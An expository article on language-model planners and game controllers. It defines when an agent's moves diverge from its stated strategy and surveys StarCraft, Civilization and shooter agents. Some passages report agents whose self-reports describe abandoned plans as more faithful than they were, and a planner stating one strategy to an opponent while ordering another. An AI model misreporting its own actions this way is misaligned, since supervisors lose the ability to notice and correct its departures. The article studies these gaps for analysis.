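# When Language-Model Agents Do Not Carry Out Their Stated Strategy in Adversarial Games

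## How a language-model planner and its controllers share the work of playing a game

An adversarial game is a game whose players want incompatible things. Examples include chess, poker, and real-time video games such as *StarCraft II* and *League of Legends*, in which the opponent keeps moving while a player thinks. Programs have played adversarial games since the 1950s, and many recent ones contain a language model, which is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. The model can read a description of the game and write out a strategy in ordinary sentences.

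In many of these agents, a language model called the *planner* chooses what the agent should try to do, and a faster component called the *controller* chooses the moves, such as which way to run and when to shoot. Some papers call the controller an executor, and an agent may have several. What the planner passes to the controller is the *interface*, which can be a sentence, a choice from a menu, a set of weights or a vector of numbers. When the planner puts its plan into words that a person can read, those words are the agent's *stated strategy*, which the moves that follow may or may not carry out.

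### Why designers split the agent

Language models are slow, which is a disadvantage only in games that keep running while they respond. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model that only scores a list of legal actions and needs about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six types of game. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol's average progress score was 1.51 out of 100, and Jev's was 13.51.

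Those were solo games such as *Tetris* and *Snake*. Delay does more harm when there is an opponent. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-player shooter in which the game and every player run on separate threads, so rivals keep moving, aiming and firing at a model while it is still reasoning. A chance to shoot or dodge may be gone before the model answers.

Language models also struggle to use game controls, and faster responses alone do not fix this. In *LOLPlay*, Yu (2026) had single models handle both planning and control in *League of Legends*, working from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 25% of the 36 tasks, all of which experienced human players could do. No run met a requirement for the model's own champion to kill an enemy champion, even though the enemies were the game's beginner-level bots. In one run, Astra spent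 145 seconds on a single response, during which its champion killed a monster and then died. Astra then clicked a spot it had chosen from the outdated screenshot, and the next recorded frame shows an inactivity warning covering that spot. Yu does not attribute such failures to delay alone, and the faster models' results support this. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash answered in three to five seconds but completed at most 5.6% of the tasks. In one recorded game, it repeatedly clicked the wrong spots in the shop until it ran out of turns.

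Controllers react within a fraction of a second, but a routine for dodging bullets doesn't assess whether the fight is worth having, so the planner chooses the strategy and the controllers carry it out. *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this division helps. In it, GPT-6.1 Sol, which needed about six seconds per call, wrote short Python programs that read the screen and acted roughly every 0.4 seconds until they handed control back. Across 120 real-time browser games, the model won 68.6% of episodes this way, compared with 38.3% under VISTA, an older setup that allows one action per call. In the games where standing still gets the player hurt, it won 62.5% with the programs and 16.7% under VISTA.

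Part of that gain came from doing more with each call. Each episode allowed only 100 calls, and a single call could now carry out a whole plan, so the new arrangement still led by 73.1% to 56.1% with the clock paused. Delegation can also save money. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the dungeon game *NetHack* in which a library of ready-made skills nearly tripled a language model's progress and cut the cost of running it by 86% per episode.

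### The two-level scheme

A few symbols make the arrangement exact. Let $t$ count the steps of the game, with one move at each step. The planner acts only at every $k$-th step, when it picks a goal $g$ from a set of possible goals. The controller acts at every step and picks an action $a$:

$$g_t \sim \pi_{\text{hi}}(\,\cdot \mid o^{\text{hi}}_t) \ \text{ if } t \text{ is a multiple of } k, \qquad g_t = g_{t-1} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

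$$a_t \sim \pi_{\text{lo}}(\,\cdot \mid o^{\text{lo}}_t,\, g_t)$$

Each $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available choices, and $\sim$ means that the agent draws its choice according to those probabilities. The notation is close to that of *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026), where the goal is the part of a computer network to defend.

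The planner's view, $o^{\text{hi}}$, is often a summary of the whole game, while the controller's view, $o^{\text{lo}}$, may cover only what one character can see. The planner also decides less often than the controller. The goal stays fixed between planner decisions, so only the controller can respond to what the opponent does in that time. In some agents the interval between planner decisions, $k$, varies because an event triggers the next decision. A program in AutoPILOT, for example, runs until it finishes, it requests help, the scene changes suddenly, or two minutes pass.

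### Kinds of controller

The oldest kind of controller is a set of hand-written rules. *Terra Nova* (2025) describes an early example from 2010, well before language models could plan. Amato and Shani's program learned to play *Civilization IV* by choosing among four broad styles of play, and a pre-programmed controller carried out the chosen style. Game studios usually write such rules as a *behaviour tree*, a prioritised list that selects a character's next action. For example, a character might find cover if badly hurt, otherwise shoot if an enemy is in sight, and otherwise keep moving.

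PUBG Ally, an artificial teammate that the studio KRAFTON released as a public beta in June 2026 for its shooter *PUBG: BATTLEGROUNDS*, works this way. Its developers told NVIDIA, which supplied the language model, that a behaviour tree handles movement, aiming and immediate combat at the speed of the game, while the language model interprets what the human player wants and issues the more deliberate orders. They said much of the engineering effort went into deciding how to divide the work between the two. AutoPILOT uses a similar approach, but its language model writes the rules itself during the game.

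Other controllers search, working out the consequences of possible moves in a model of the game and choosing the best. In the perimeter-defence game of *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026), language models direct both the defenders of a region and the intruders trying to enter it. Each defender gets a task, such as pursuing an intruder or holding a station, once per second of game time. Model predictive control then turns the task into motion every tenth of a second, so $k$ is 10. At each step, it computes a short sequence of accelerations, applies the first part and then recomputes. A call to the planner took about two seconds of real time, but the simulation was paused during each call, so the results reflect the quality of the decisions and not the effect of the delay.

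The third common kind of controller is a learned policy, a network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a numerical reward. Once trained, it maps observations to actions very quickly. Designers can train a separate network for each goal or a single network that takes the goal as an extra input, called a *goal-conditioned policy*. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (Nair and Karim, 2026) uses one goal-conditioned policy for five computer-controlled fighters. The language model Mistral 7B picks one of four tactical tags, such as "Surround" or "Aggressive", which the network receives along with its observations. It picks a tag every five seconds, and the fight can change a lot in that time.

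Finally, one model can be both planner and controller, as in LOLPlay. It writes its reasoning or a plan, then produces the action itself. In the symbols above, $\pi_{\text{hi}}$ and $\pi_{\text{lo}}$ are the same network, and the interface is the text the model has just written. There is no separate controller to misinterpret the plan, but the action can still fail to follow from it.

### Electronic Arts' King of the Hill agents

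A system from the game publisher Electronic Arts is a small but complete example of this arrangement. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026) built an arena where two teams of two fight over a small zone. The first team to hold the zone for eight seconds in total wins. A team loses half its progress whenever one of its members dies, and a match without a winner after 60 seconds is a draw.

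The planner is Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model from Google. About twice a second, it receives a short description of the game that uses words in place of most numbers. For example, health is high, medium or low, and the zone is near or far. The description also says whether an enemy is visible. The planner then assigns each of its two agents one of four skills. Navigate heads for the zone, Combat engages visible enemies, Secure defends the zone from inside, and Retreat runs for a health pickup. The prompt doesn't allow explanations, so the planner outputs only two digits. For example, "1,3" assigns Navigate to the first agent and Secure to the second.

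Hösch and colleagues trained the four skills independently as separate networks, for 10 million steps each, in practice scenes that isolated one objective and contained simplified opponents. Each skill receives 20 numbers describing the game from its agent's position and, 12.5 times a second, sets how the agent moves, turns, jumps and fires. The skill therefore makes roughly six moves for each decision by the planner.

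This team played against two others. One followed a hand-crafted behaviour tree that had access to the same information as the planner. The other used a single learned policy, trained on the whole task rather than on separate skills. Each pairing played 1,000 matches.

| Pairing | First team won | Second team won | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tree against planner with skills | 51.5% | 46.4% | 2.1% |
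| Planner with skills against single learned policy | 67.0% | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Behaviour tree against single learned policy | 72.2% | 16.8% | 11.0% |

Hösch and colleagues call the planner's team and the behaviour tree statistically equivalent, but their results don't quite show that. The behaviour tree's five-point lead over 1,000 matches could be chance (p = 0.103), but its true lead could also be as large as about 11 points. Against human teams, the planner's team did best, winning 25.6% of 90 matches, compared with 13.3% for the behaviour tree and 1.1% for the single policy, though only 15 people took part.

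The single policy won least often, even though it killed about two opponents for every death of its own, compared with 0.9 for the planner's team and 0.4 for the behaviour tree. It had learned to fight in a game that rewards holding ground. One would expect this weakness in a fast controller with no strategy above it, but the single policy also had less information, since each of its agents saw only its own surroundings.

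It is harder to tell how much of the planner's success came from its planning. The behaviour tree had its own rule-based aim and typically hit with 96% of its shots, against 32% for the planner's team, so their matches compared shooting accuracy as well as strategy. The researchers also did not test a team that chose among the four skills at random, which would have shown how much the choice of skill matters.

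Hösch and colleagues suggest possible reasons why the planner's team did not beat the behaviour tree, though they did not measure how often each occurred. The planner is given the name of the skill in use and the agent's rough situation, but has no information about what the skill's network will do next. It may also switch skills too early, since it makes a new decision every half second and so has many chances to abandon a skill halfway. Finally, switching may start a skill in a state unlike any in its training. For example, an agent that goes from Combat to Retreat in the middle of a firefight may be in a situation that the Retreat network never encountered in training.

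The planner's output would not reveal these problems, because a match log would list only the names of the skills it chose. Those names are the designers' labels, and each skill's network does whatever its reward trained it to do. The reward for Secure gave 0.05 for each step inside the zone and 3.0 for a kill, so one kill was worth as much as sixty steps in the zone. An agent told to secure the zone might well leave it to chase an opponent, depending on how its network was trained.

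The two-level scheme also does not guarantee that the controllers' moves, which the opponent faces, match the planner's words, which a person supervising the agent reads. The goal $g_t$ is only one of the controller's inputs, and a controller that ignored it completely would still satisfy the second equation.

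## What counts as a divergence from a stated strategy

An agent *diverges* from its stated strategy when it does something the strategy rules out, while the strategy is still in force and the agent could still follow it. An agent that openly drops its strategy or can no longer follow it isn't diverging, though it may be playing badly.

It is easiest to apply this to one *commitment* at a time, meaning a single checkable item in a strategy, such as founding a city by turn 30. Let $P$ be the set of all complete games in which the agent keeps the commitment, and let $h$ be everything that has happened so far. The moves that keep the commitment alive are then

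$$K(h) = \{\, m : \text{some game in } P \text{ starts with } h \text{ followed by } m \,\}$$

where $m$ can be any move open to the agent at that point. The agent diverges when it makes a move outside $K(h)$, provided that $K(h)$ isn't empty and the planner has not withdrawn the commitment. The move $m$ is what the agent's side actually does in the game, which may differ from what its controller tried to do.

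Under this definition an agent can break a commitment only once, because afterwards $K(h)$ is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to walk home by the shortest route but takes a wrong turn. Only the wrong turn counts as a divergence, because the shortest route is no longer available after it.

The definition is also lenient about delay. An agent that has promised to found a city by turn 30 can spend twenty turns building warships without diverging, as long as it still has time to found the city. If the promise has no deadline, the agent can put it off until the game is nearly over. Measures of follow-through avoid this problem because they count the share of commitments that an agent carries out within a set time.

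Vague strategies are a bigger problem. If a planner writes "play a balanced game", $K(h)$ contains almost every legal move, so the agent can hardly violate its strategy. If every plan were this vague, the agent would have a near-perfect record of following them, but the plans would be useless to readers. The tactical tags in Nair and Karim's combat game are only slightly more specific. "Aggressive" presumably rules out running away for the whole five seconds, but it is hard to say what else it excludes.

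Even a definite strategy leaves many details open. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, and a controller that fills in the missing parts is working as intended. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) makes a similar allowance in its scoring guide for language-model agents. The evaluator first breaks the plan into units that the agent can carry out. Extra actions then count against the agent only if they replace one of those units or prevent its completion. In a game, it makes sense to define the units before watching the match, because a loosely worded plan is easy to interpret afterwards in a way that fits whatever happened.

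### A planner that promises to hold a bridge

Suppose the planner in a turn-based war game writes on turn 1, "hold the bridge and do not attack before turn 10". The enemy is camped on the far bank. The strategy contains two commitments. The agent must stay to defend the bridge, whether or not the defence succeeds, and it must not attack before turn 10.

If the units attack on turn 4 and the planner has not changed the strategy, they diverge from it, because they could have stayed where they were and any attack on turn 4 breaks the second commitment. Units that shoot back at an enemy storming the bridge are arguably holding it rather than attacking, but crossing the river and burning the enemy's camp clearly breaks the commitment.

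An agent whose attack breaks its stated strategy has diverged from that strategy even if the attack wins the game. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating how an agent's goals, plans and actions fit together, likewise counts leaving out a planned step as a failure of adherence, regardless of its effect on the final output. Judging adherence separately from the outcome also helps in interpreting successes. Liu, Dehghan and Ganhotra (2026), who analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent in *From Plan to Action*, point out that unless someone checks whether the agent complied with its plan, a correct solution could reflect sound strategic reasoning or something else, such as test answers that had leaked into the model's training data.

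Conversely, if the units hold the bridge and lose, that is not a divergence. They followed a bad strategy, or perhaps a good one with bad luck. Liu and colleagues found that their programming agents performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan, which would be strange if the agents had ignored the plan.

Now suppose the opponent destroys the bridge on turn 4. The units can no longer hold it, so the opponent's move has emptied $K(h)$ for that commitment. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, in which a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. The man fails to do what he intended, but Anscombe would not call this a mistake in his performance.

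The commitment not to attack, however, still applies after the bridge is lost. If the units attack on turn 6, they break it, since they could have waited. If the ban only made sense as part of defending the bridge, the planner has a good reason to withdraw it, but the written strategy rules out the attack until the planner does so.

The units may also stay put for the wrong reason. Suppose that the controller orders an attack on turn 4, but a fallen tree blocks the road and the units don't move. Their play contains nothing that the strategy rules out, so this is not a divergence. Still, it would be a stretch to say that they carried out the strategy, since they would have attacked if the road had been clear. Frost describes such accidental successes as being in "merely external accord" with a standard. A record of the units' positions would look the same if the controller had ordered them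 to hold, so agreement between plan and play is weaker evidence of carrying out the strategy than it may seem.

### Changing the plan

In another version of the game, the planner sees on turn 4 that most of the enemy's army has marched away and writes "the far bank is weakly defended, attack now". The units attack. This is *replanning*, an open change of strategy in response to new information, and the attack follows the new strategy.

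If the units attack on turn 4 and the planner doesn't approve the attack until turn 5, the attack still counts as a divergence because it came before the approval. Under the scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, the evaluator likewise uses a revised plan only if the agent explicitly revised it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* has separate headings for adherence to the original plan and to the revised one.

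Sometimes it is unclear whether the planner has withdrawn a commitment. If it writes only "train more archers" on turn 4, the ban on attacking would lapse in the two-level scheme, where each new goal replaces the previous one, but would stay in force in an agent that keeps a running list of orders. Anyone counting divergences therefore needs to know how the agent stores its plans. People also drop plans without deciding to, and Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's theory needs an additional norm mainly to cover such cases.

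Bratman's theory is more helpful on when an open change of plan is reasonable. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do, and plans help with both. A person who decides now what to do later can start on the preliminary steps. Plans need to be fairly stable for this to work, because someone who keeps starting from scratch gets little benefit from having planned, but new information can make it foolish to carry on.

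People rarely deliberate about which of these applies. They have habits of reconsidering in some circumstances and not in others, and Bratman argues that sticking with a plan can be reasonable because the habit that leads to it is a good one. In the bridge game, a planner with good habits would reconsider when the enemy's army leaves, since the plan presumably assumed that the army would stay, but probably not when the weather changes.

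The case is harder when someone does stop to deliberate and sees that a different plan would be better. Sticking to the old plan just because sticking to plans is a good habit would then look like rule-worship. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman limits the appeal to good habits to avoid this result for human beings. But he conjectures that a theory without the limit may be more appropriate for designing an artificial planner with limited resources. A designer could then choose whichever policy for reconsidering plans works best overall, even if it sometimes keeps the planner on a plan that the planner can see is inferior.

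How often a planner reconsiders also affects what a count of divergences means. A planner that writes a new strategy before every move will almost never diverge, because each strategy covers only one move. Its strategies also won't help predict the game more than one move ahead. The Electronic Arts planner, which chooses skills twice a second, comes close to this. A low count is much more informative if the planner rarely changed its strategy.

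### Orders, records and announcements

Finally, suppose the planner tells the opponent it will hold the bridge until turn 10, but privately orders its units to attack on turn 4, and they do. The planner lied to the opponent, but this is not a divergence because the controllers carried out the planner's actual strategy.

The sentence "we will hold the bridge until turn 10" could be an order to the units, a forecast, or a message meant to fool an enemy. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) shows why such differences matter with the example of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective writes "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the detective's list.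 Anscombe calls the shopper's mistake one of performance and the detective's one of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that whether the error lies in the list or in what happened depends on the list's role.

A stated strategy is a plan for play, so if the plan is to hold the bridge and the units attack, the mistake is in the play. A match log is a record of play, so if it has the units holding the bridge when they were attacking, the log should be corrected. Language models often write both kinds of text and can mix them up. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined agents that write a plan, act, and then report what they did. When an agent had abandoned its plan, its report tended to describe its actions as closer to the plan than they were.

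In Anscombe's example, buying margarine is a mistake in performance whether the man wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him. The same definition of divergence can therefore cover both an agent whose planner sends orders to a separate controller and a single model that writes a plan and then acts on it. The single model is closer to another of Anscombe's examples, in which someone thinks "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Felix (2015), in *Slips, Thoughts and Actions*, calls such errors slips, meaning errors in performance that violate the agent's own governing intention.

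A further difficulty is that a planner with a separate controller may not know what its units are doing. Anscombe imagines someone who directs the building of a house only by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) defends a reading in which the director knows what the house is like if the workers carry out the orders. If they don't, the director doesn't know, even if every order was sensible. A planner that gets no news from the front and writes "our units are holding the bridge" on turn 5 is in much the same position. If the units attacked on turn 4, the sentence is false because of what they did, but anyone who trusts it will still be wrong about the game.

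### Where a break can occur

A planner's decision passes through five stages: its reasoning, the strategy it states, the command it sends, the action the controller chooses, and the effect in the game. Any stage after the first can fail to match the one before it.

| Where the break occurs | Example from the bridge game | Is it a divergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Between reasoning and stated strategy | The planner works out that it should attack on turn 4, but writes "hold the bridge and do not attack before turn 10" | Not if the units hold |
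| Between stated strategy and command | The planner writes "hold" but sends the controller the code for "attack" | Yes, if the units attack before turn 10 |
| Between command and action | The controller receives "hold" but attacks, because its training rewarded kills | Yes, if the attack comes before turn 10 |
| Between action and effect | The controller leaves the units idle, and the game makes idle units charge any enemy they can see | Yes, if the controller could have prevented the charge |

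A planner can conclude that one strategy is better and then write down another. This mismatch can go unnoticed for a whole game because the controllers carry out the written strategy faithfully, so the play matches what the planner wrote.

Not every agent has all five links. The Electronic Arts planner writes no reasoning, and its two digits serve as both strategy and command. A single model that plans and then acts sends no separate command, but it can still have trouble at the last link. This happened to GPT-6 Astra in *League of Legends* when it clicked a spot that an inactivity warning had probably covered by then.

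A divergence does not show which link failed. The units could attack on turn 4 because the planner sent the wrong code, the controller ignored the right one, or the game took over idle units. A record of the moves alone could look identical in all three cases. Failures can also cancel out. If the planner sends "attack" by mistake but a fallen tree stops the units, the play still matches the written strategy. Finding the cause requires a record of what happened at each link, which many agents don't keep.

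### Whether a controller can disobey

One might object that controllers cannot violate a strategy, because a behaviour tree has no intentions and perhaps a trained network has none either. Frost holds that things without minds, such as rocks and pistons, do not make mistakes. Frost also calls it petulant to complain that a pair of jeans *ought* to fit, since jeans can't do anything about it.

A divergence occurs when the agent's side makes a move that the stated strategy does not allow, regardless of what goes on inside the controller. If a passenger presses the button for the fifth floor and the lift stops at the third, it has stopped at the wrong floor, whether or not lifts can make mistakes. Anscombe's shopping list helps to settle whether a mismatch counts against the words or the play, and using it this way does not require the controller to have a mind. Honest errors also count as divergences.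 A controller that sends its units to defend the wrong bridge diverges from the strategy even if everything inside it was directed at holding the right one.

A divergence therefore need not be anyone's fault, or even bad. Suppose the enemy starts laying explosives under the bridge on turn 4, and the planner will not act again until turn 8. Attacking immediately may be the best move available, but it is still a divergence because the strategy included no exception for explosives.

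The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that plans in general are resources for action, not specifications of it, which would make departures from them ordinary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* offers some support for this view, concluding that "Divergence was not deviance." Its agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps, and this made no difference to whether a human later intervened.

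Some of those abandoned steps may not be divergences in the sense used here, since a step can become impossible or a new plan can replace it. The lack of intervention is also weak evidence that the departures were harmless, because people cannot object to departures they haven't noticed, and the agents' reports made them harder to notice. In the bridge game, an ally who had sent troops elsewhere because the planner promised not to attack before turn 10 would have good reason to object to the attack on turn 4, even if it succeeded.

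## How a plan changes meaning on its way to the controllers

A program usually converts the plan into a code, a number or a command in a fixed format before the controllers receive it, and the conversion can weaken the plan or drop part of it. In the bridge game, the planner wrote "hold" and then sent the code for "attack". Real interfaces tend to fail in less obvious ways, and how they fail depends on how much they leave the controllers to decide.

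### Plans that only adjust the controllers' preferences

The loosest interfaces leave the moves to the controllers and only make some of them more attractive. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Vox Deorum*, built an agent with such an interface for *Civilization V*, in which players develop rival civilisations over hundreds of turns. They used Vox Populi, a fan-made version of the game with stronger computer players, and replaced only its strategy module with a language model. After each of its turns, the model reads a report on the game and picks options from menus. Vox Populi's search algorithms then move the units and decide what the cities build, as they would if the original module had picked the same options.

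The menus offer four overall aims, such as conquest or a cultural victory, and narrower strategies with names like "EarlyExpansion" and "LosingWars". Most of these choices reach the algorithms as weights. "EmpireDefenseCritical", for example, shifts the algorithms towards protecting the homeland but doesn't order any particular unit to stay there. The exceptions are technologies and policies, where the model chooses the next one directly. In diplomacy, the model can only adjust the 26 numbers of a persona, such as its boldness, loyalty and bias towards war. It cannot declare war or propose a treaty, and the game's own program decides whom to fight.

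An invented example shows how a weight can leave the play unchanged. Suppose that the search algorithm scores attacking at 10 and defending at 7, and always picks the higher score. The planner chooses a defensive strategy that raises the defence score by 30%:

$$7 \times 1.3 = 9.1 < 10$$

The units still attack. If $w$ is the number that multiplies the defence score, they defend only when $7w > 10$, which takes an increase of more than about 43%. A planner that never sees the two scores can't tell whether 30% is enough. If the attack score fell to 9 on the next turn, the same 30% increase would make the units defend, so the army's behaviour would change even though the plan had not.

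The plan's effect also depends on the details of the search. If the algorithm instead chose at random in proportion to the scores, the 30% increase would raise the chance of defending from 41% to 48%. The plan would then have some effect on every decision, but that effect would be noticeable only over many decisions.

The attack in this example is a divergence only if the planner's wording ruled it out. An agent that plans to "give defence a higher priority" can still attack. If the planner wrote "Stay home and defend", the fault lies between the stated strategy and the command, because a 30% increase was too weak to express that order. The models in Vox Deorum write a rationale of this more definite kind with each decision, but the search algorithms that act as controllers never receive it. Its only use in the game is to remind the model of its reasoning on the next turn, so it isn't a record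 of the agent's orders.

### What the Civilization results show

Chen and colleagues ran 2,327 complete four-player games. Vox Populi's original module chose the first player's strategies in 919 of them, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in 983, and GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 425. Standard Vox Populi players filled the other three places. After adjustment for the civilisation played, GPT-OSS-120B's win rate was 2.65 percentage points lower than the original module's (p = 0.182), and GLM-4.6's was 1.61 points lower (p = 0.534).

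The researchers call these win rates statistically tied. The p-values are still consistent with a true shortfall of nearly seven points for either model, but a much larger one is unlikely. The tie also doesn't show that the controllers carried out the models' plans, because all four players used the same algorithms for their moves, and those algorithms might play reasonably well under almost any strategy.

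How the models won is more informative. GPT-OSS-120B spent 44.2 percentage points more of its time aiming for conquest than the original module did, and its wins by conquest were 31.5 points more common. Its choice of aim evidently affected the play. GLM-4.6 spent 15.6 points more of its time aiming for a cultural victory, yet its cultural victories were 9.7 points less common, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.065). The controllers may still have followed GLM-4.6's aim, since an agent can pursue a cultural victory faithfully and fail to get one. But its stated aim would have been a poor predictor of how it would win.

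Chen and colleagues warn of a more specific gap. Because the models influence diplomacy only through the persona, what happens may differ from what a model intends, such as when a civilisation declares war while unprepared. They give this as a reason the results might underestimate the models, but don't report how often it happened. The gap matters even more to someone reading the plan, because going to war is one of the most consequential moves in the game and the plan contains no instruction to do it.

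They also noticed that the models sometimes switched to "WinningWars" when losing, which hastened their defeat. According to the menu, this setting increases attacks, reduces spending on defence and suits a player whose wars are going well. The menu also had "LosingWars", which concentrates on survival.

The setting calls for more attacks, so a controller that attacks more is doing what the planner chose, even though the setting's name contradicts the state of the war. This is a bad plan rather than a divergence, because the planner misjudged the war or misunderstood the option before the plan reached the interface. Chen and colleagues describe such choices as wishful thinking, which their prompt had told the models to avoid. They present the observation as anecdotal, so it can't be used to estimate how common the mistake is.

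The name "WinningWars", which comes from Vox Populi's own list of strategies, may have contributed to this. It appears to describe a situation, but a language model could easily take it for an aim. A person reading the log could also be misled into thinking the war was going well. That reader would be treating an entry from the shopping list in Anscombe's example as part of the detective's record.

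### Orders that get lost or repaired

Other interfaces pass on specific orders, which leaves the controllers less room for interpretation but adds more parts that can go wrong. An early example is SwarmBrain (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a *StarCraft II* agent built around GPT-3.5-turbo. In one call, the model writes a numbered list of orders in English. In another, it translates them into a fixed pattern that names a unit, an action and a target. A Python program then extracts these parts and sends them to the game, holding any order that isn't possible yet until the necessary buildings or resources exist.

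Shao and colleagues print some of the English orders next to their translations. In the opening of one match, the planner ordered a speed upgrade for Roaches, a type of ground unit, at a building called the Roach Warren. The researchers say that the Roach Warren doesn't offer that upgrade and that the order did little harm. It would not count as a divergence, since the agent could not have followed it. The order just before it was to train Roaches, but the translation replaced this with a second copy of the upgrade order. The researchers discuss the impossible upgrade but not the lost order, which readers can find only by comparing the two lists line by line.

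Some of the other orders also changed on the way:

| Order in the plan | What it became | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Train Roaches | Research the Roach speed upgrade | The order was lost |
| Scout the opponent's expansions with Zerglings | Send Zerglings to the opponent's main base | The destination |
| Build a gas extractor at base A2 | Build it with a worker from another base, as A2 has none | The worker |
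| If the defence succeeds, counter-attack at B1 or B2 | Counter-attack at B1; counter-attack at B2 | The condition and the choice |

The new destination and the new worker are deliberate repairs. When an order lacks a usable location, SwarmBrain's program searches it for words like "opponent" and fills in B1, where the enemy starts. The Zerglings therefore scout the enemy's starting base instead of the expansions, which are a player's additional bases. Borrowing a worker does less harm, because the extractor still ends up where the planner specified. Neither repair changes the English plan, so someone reading it can't tell whether the program followed it.

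The counter-attack is a more serious case. The plan called for the army to attack only after successfully defending its own base, but the command format has fields only for a unit, an action and a target, so it can't express that condition. The program delays an order only until the game's rules allow it, and they allow an attack at any time. An army following the translated orders could therefore leave in the middle of the defence, which would depart from the stated strategy even if every component after the translation worked correctly.

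Holding orders back also risks acting on outdated decisions. By the time the agent has the resources for a building, that building may no longer make sense, but the agent may still build it unless the planner's next list cancels the order.

SwarmBrain seems to have lost some games because of these problems. It won every match against the game's four easier computer opponents, but lost 7 of 30 at the "Hard" level. Shao and colleagues attribute three of the losses to orders that the Python scripts did not execute correctly, two to poor economic decisions, and two to armies with the wrong mix of units. Seven losses is a small sample, and the researchers diagnosed them themselves, but by this count the interface caused at least as many losses as either kind of bad strategy.

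### Rejecting a malformed plan

HIVE, a system from later in 2024, rejects a faulty plan instead of repairing it. It lets one person command an army of up to 2,000 units. In *Harnessing Language for Coordination*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2024) tested it in battles against a scripted opponent. The person describes a plan in ordinary language, and a language model rewrites it as a series of steps in a fixed format. Each step lists groups of units by number and assigns every group a position and one of five behaviour trees. The program raises an error if the format is wrong or if the plan names a unit or behaviour tree that doesn't exist.

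The format can also express some conditions, since a step may list other steps that must come before it. The planner can therefore order an attack that begins only after two groups have reached their positions. SwarmBrain's format could not express such an order.

Good models had little trouble with the format. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote only one invalid plan in 50, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B couldn't follow the format and won no battles. But Sonnet won only 19 of the 50, so most of its failed plans were valid. (A newer version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won 26.) The check can catch a unit number that doesn't exist, but not a plan that sends archers to the wrong side of the river.

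Strictness can do harm in a live game, because HIVE never asks the model to try again and units that have never received an order do nothing. One wrong number could leave a whole army standing still while the enemy advances, whereas SwarmBrain's program would at least have sent the army somewhere. But HIVE's error is more useful than a silent repair to someone reviewing the game afterwards, because it shows that the agent did not use the plan.

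A valid plan can also come with an inaccurate explanation. In an example from Anne and colleagues, a player asked the model to defend every bridge on a map. The model replied that there were ten bridges, five on the northern river and four on the southern one, then divided the army into nine groups. The plan covered all nine actual bridges and won. The controllers received the group assignments but not the count of ten, so the miscount did not affect the battle. A supervisor who checked only the explanation would have worried that one bridge was undefended.

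In the same reply, the model writes that the units will defend their positions once they arrive, but it gives the spearmen a close-range attack routine, which moves a unit towards the nearest enemy it can see. Spearmen meant to defend a bridge may therefore walk off it to meet the enemy. That worked here, but a reader would not have expected it from the model's description.

### Invalid actions

A planner with more commands to choose from has more ways to get one wrong. *LLM-PySC2* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) gave language models more than 100 commands for one of the three factions in *StarCraft II*, many of which require a particular unit's ID number or a pair of coordinates. The models sometimes produced invalid actions, mistook allies for enemies, and confused coordinates on the main screen with those on the small overview map. Mixed-up coordinates are probably harder to catch than invalid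 actions, because the same two numbers can be a legal position on both maps. The game would then accept the order and send the units to the wrong place.

Some experiments passed more of the work from one language model to another. In the simplest arrangement, GPT-4o-mini gave broad orders, the software worked out the details, and GPT-4o-mini won 11 of 12 games at the third of seven difficulty levels. It won none when additional language-model agents took over detailed control of the army, and none when an additional agent chose where to put the buildings. Li and colleagues found that the agents' messages contained mistakes and that the agents receiving them tended to trust them anyway. But the additional agents also had harder jobs than giving the software simplified commands, and they often did them badly, so these results don't show how much the messages contributed to the drop in wins.

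Later designs mostly keep invalid actions from reaching the game. Vox Deorum does this with menus. SAGA, an agent for a *Civilization*-style game (Jin, Chen and colleagues, *SAGA*, 2026), gives each controller a list of currently legal actions. If the controller answers with anything else, the program prompts it again, up to five times, and then has the unit or city do nothing. A unit that was ordered to move may therefore stand idle for a turn. A legal action can also be the wrong one, as with the mixed-up coordinates.

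### A separate plan for each controller

SAGA's main change to the interface is to divide the plan. Jin and colleagues argue that a planner that writes one plan for everything overreacts to emergencies. When an enemy army approaches, for example, it stops building the granaries and marketplaces that would have helped later. SAGA's planner instead writes separate instructions, which a program sends to six controllers that handle technology, government, diplomacy, cities, civilian units and military units. Each controller is another call to the same language model. Cities and units get new instructions every turn, while technology and diplomacy follow goals that normally stay in place for six turns.

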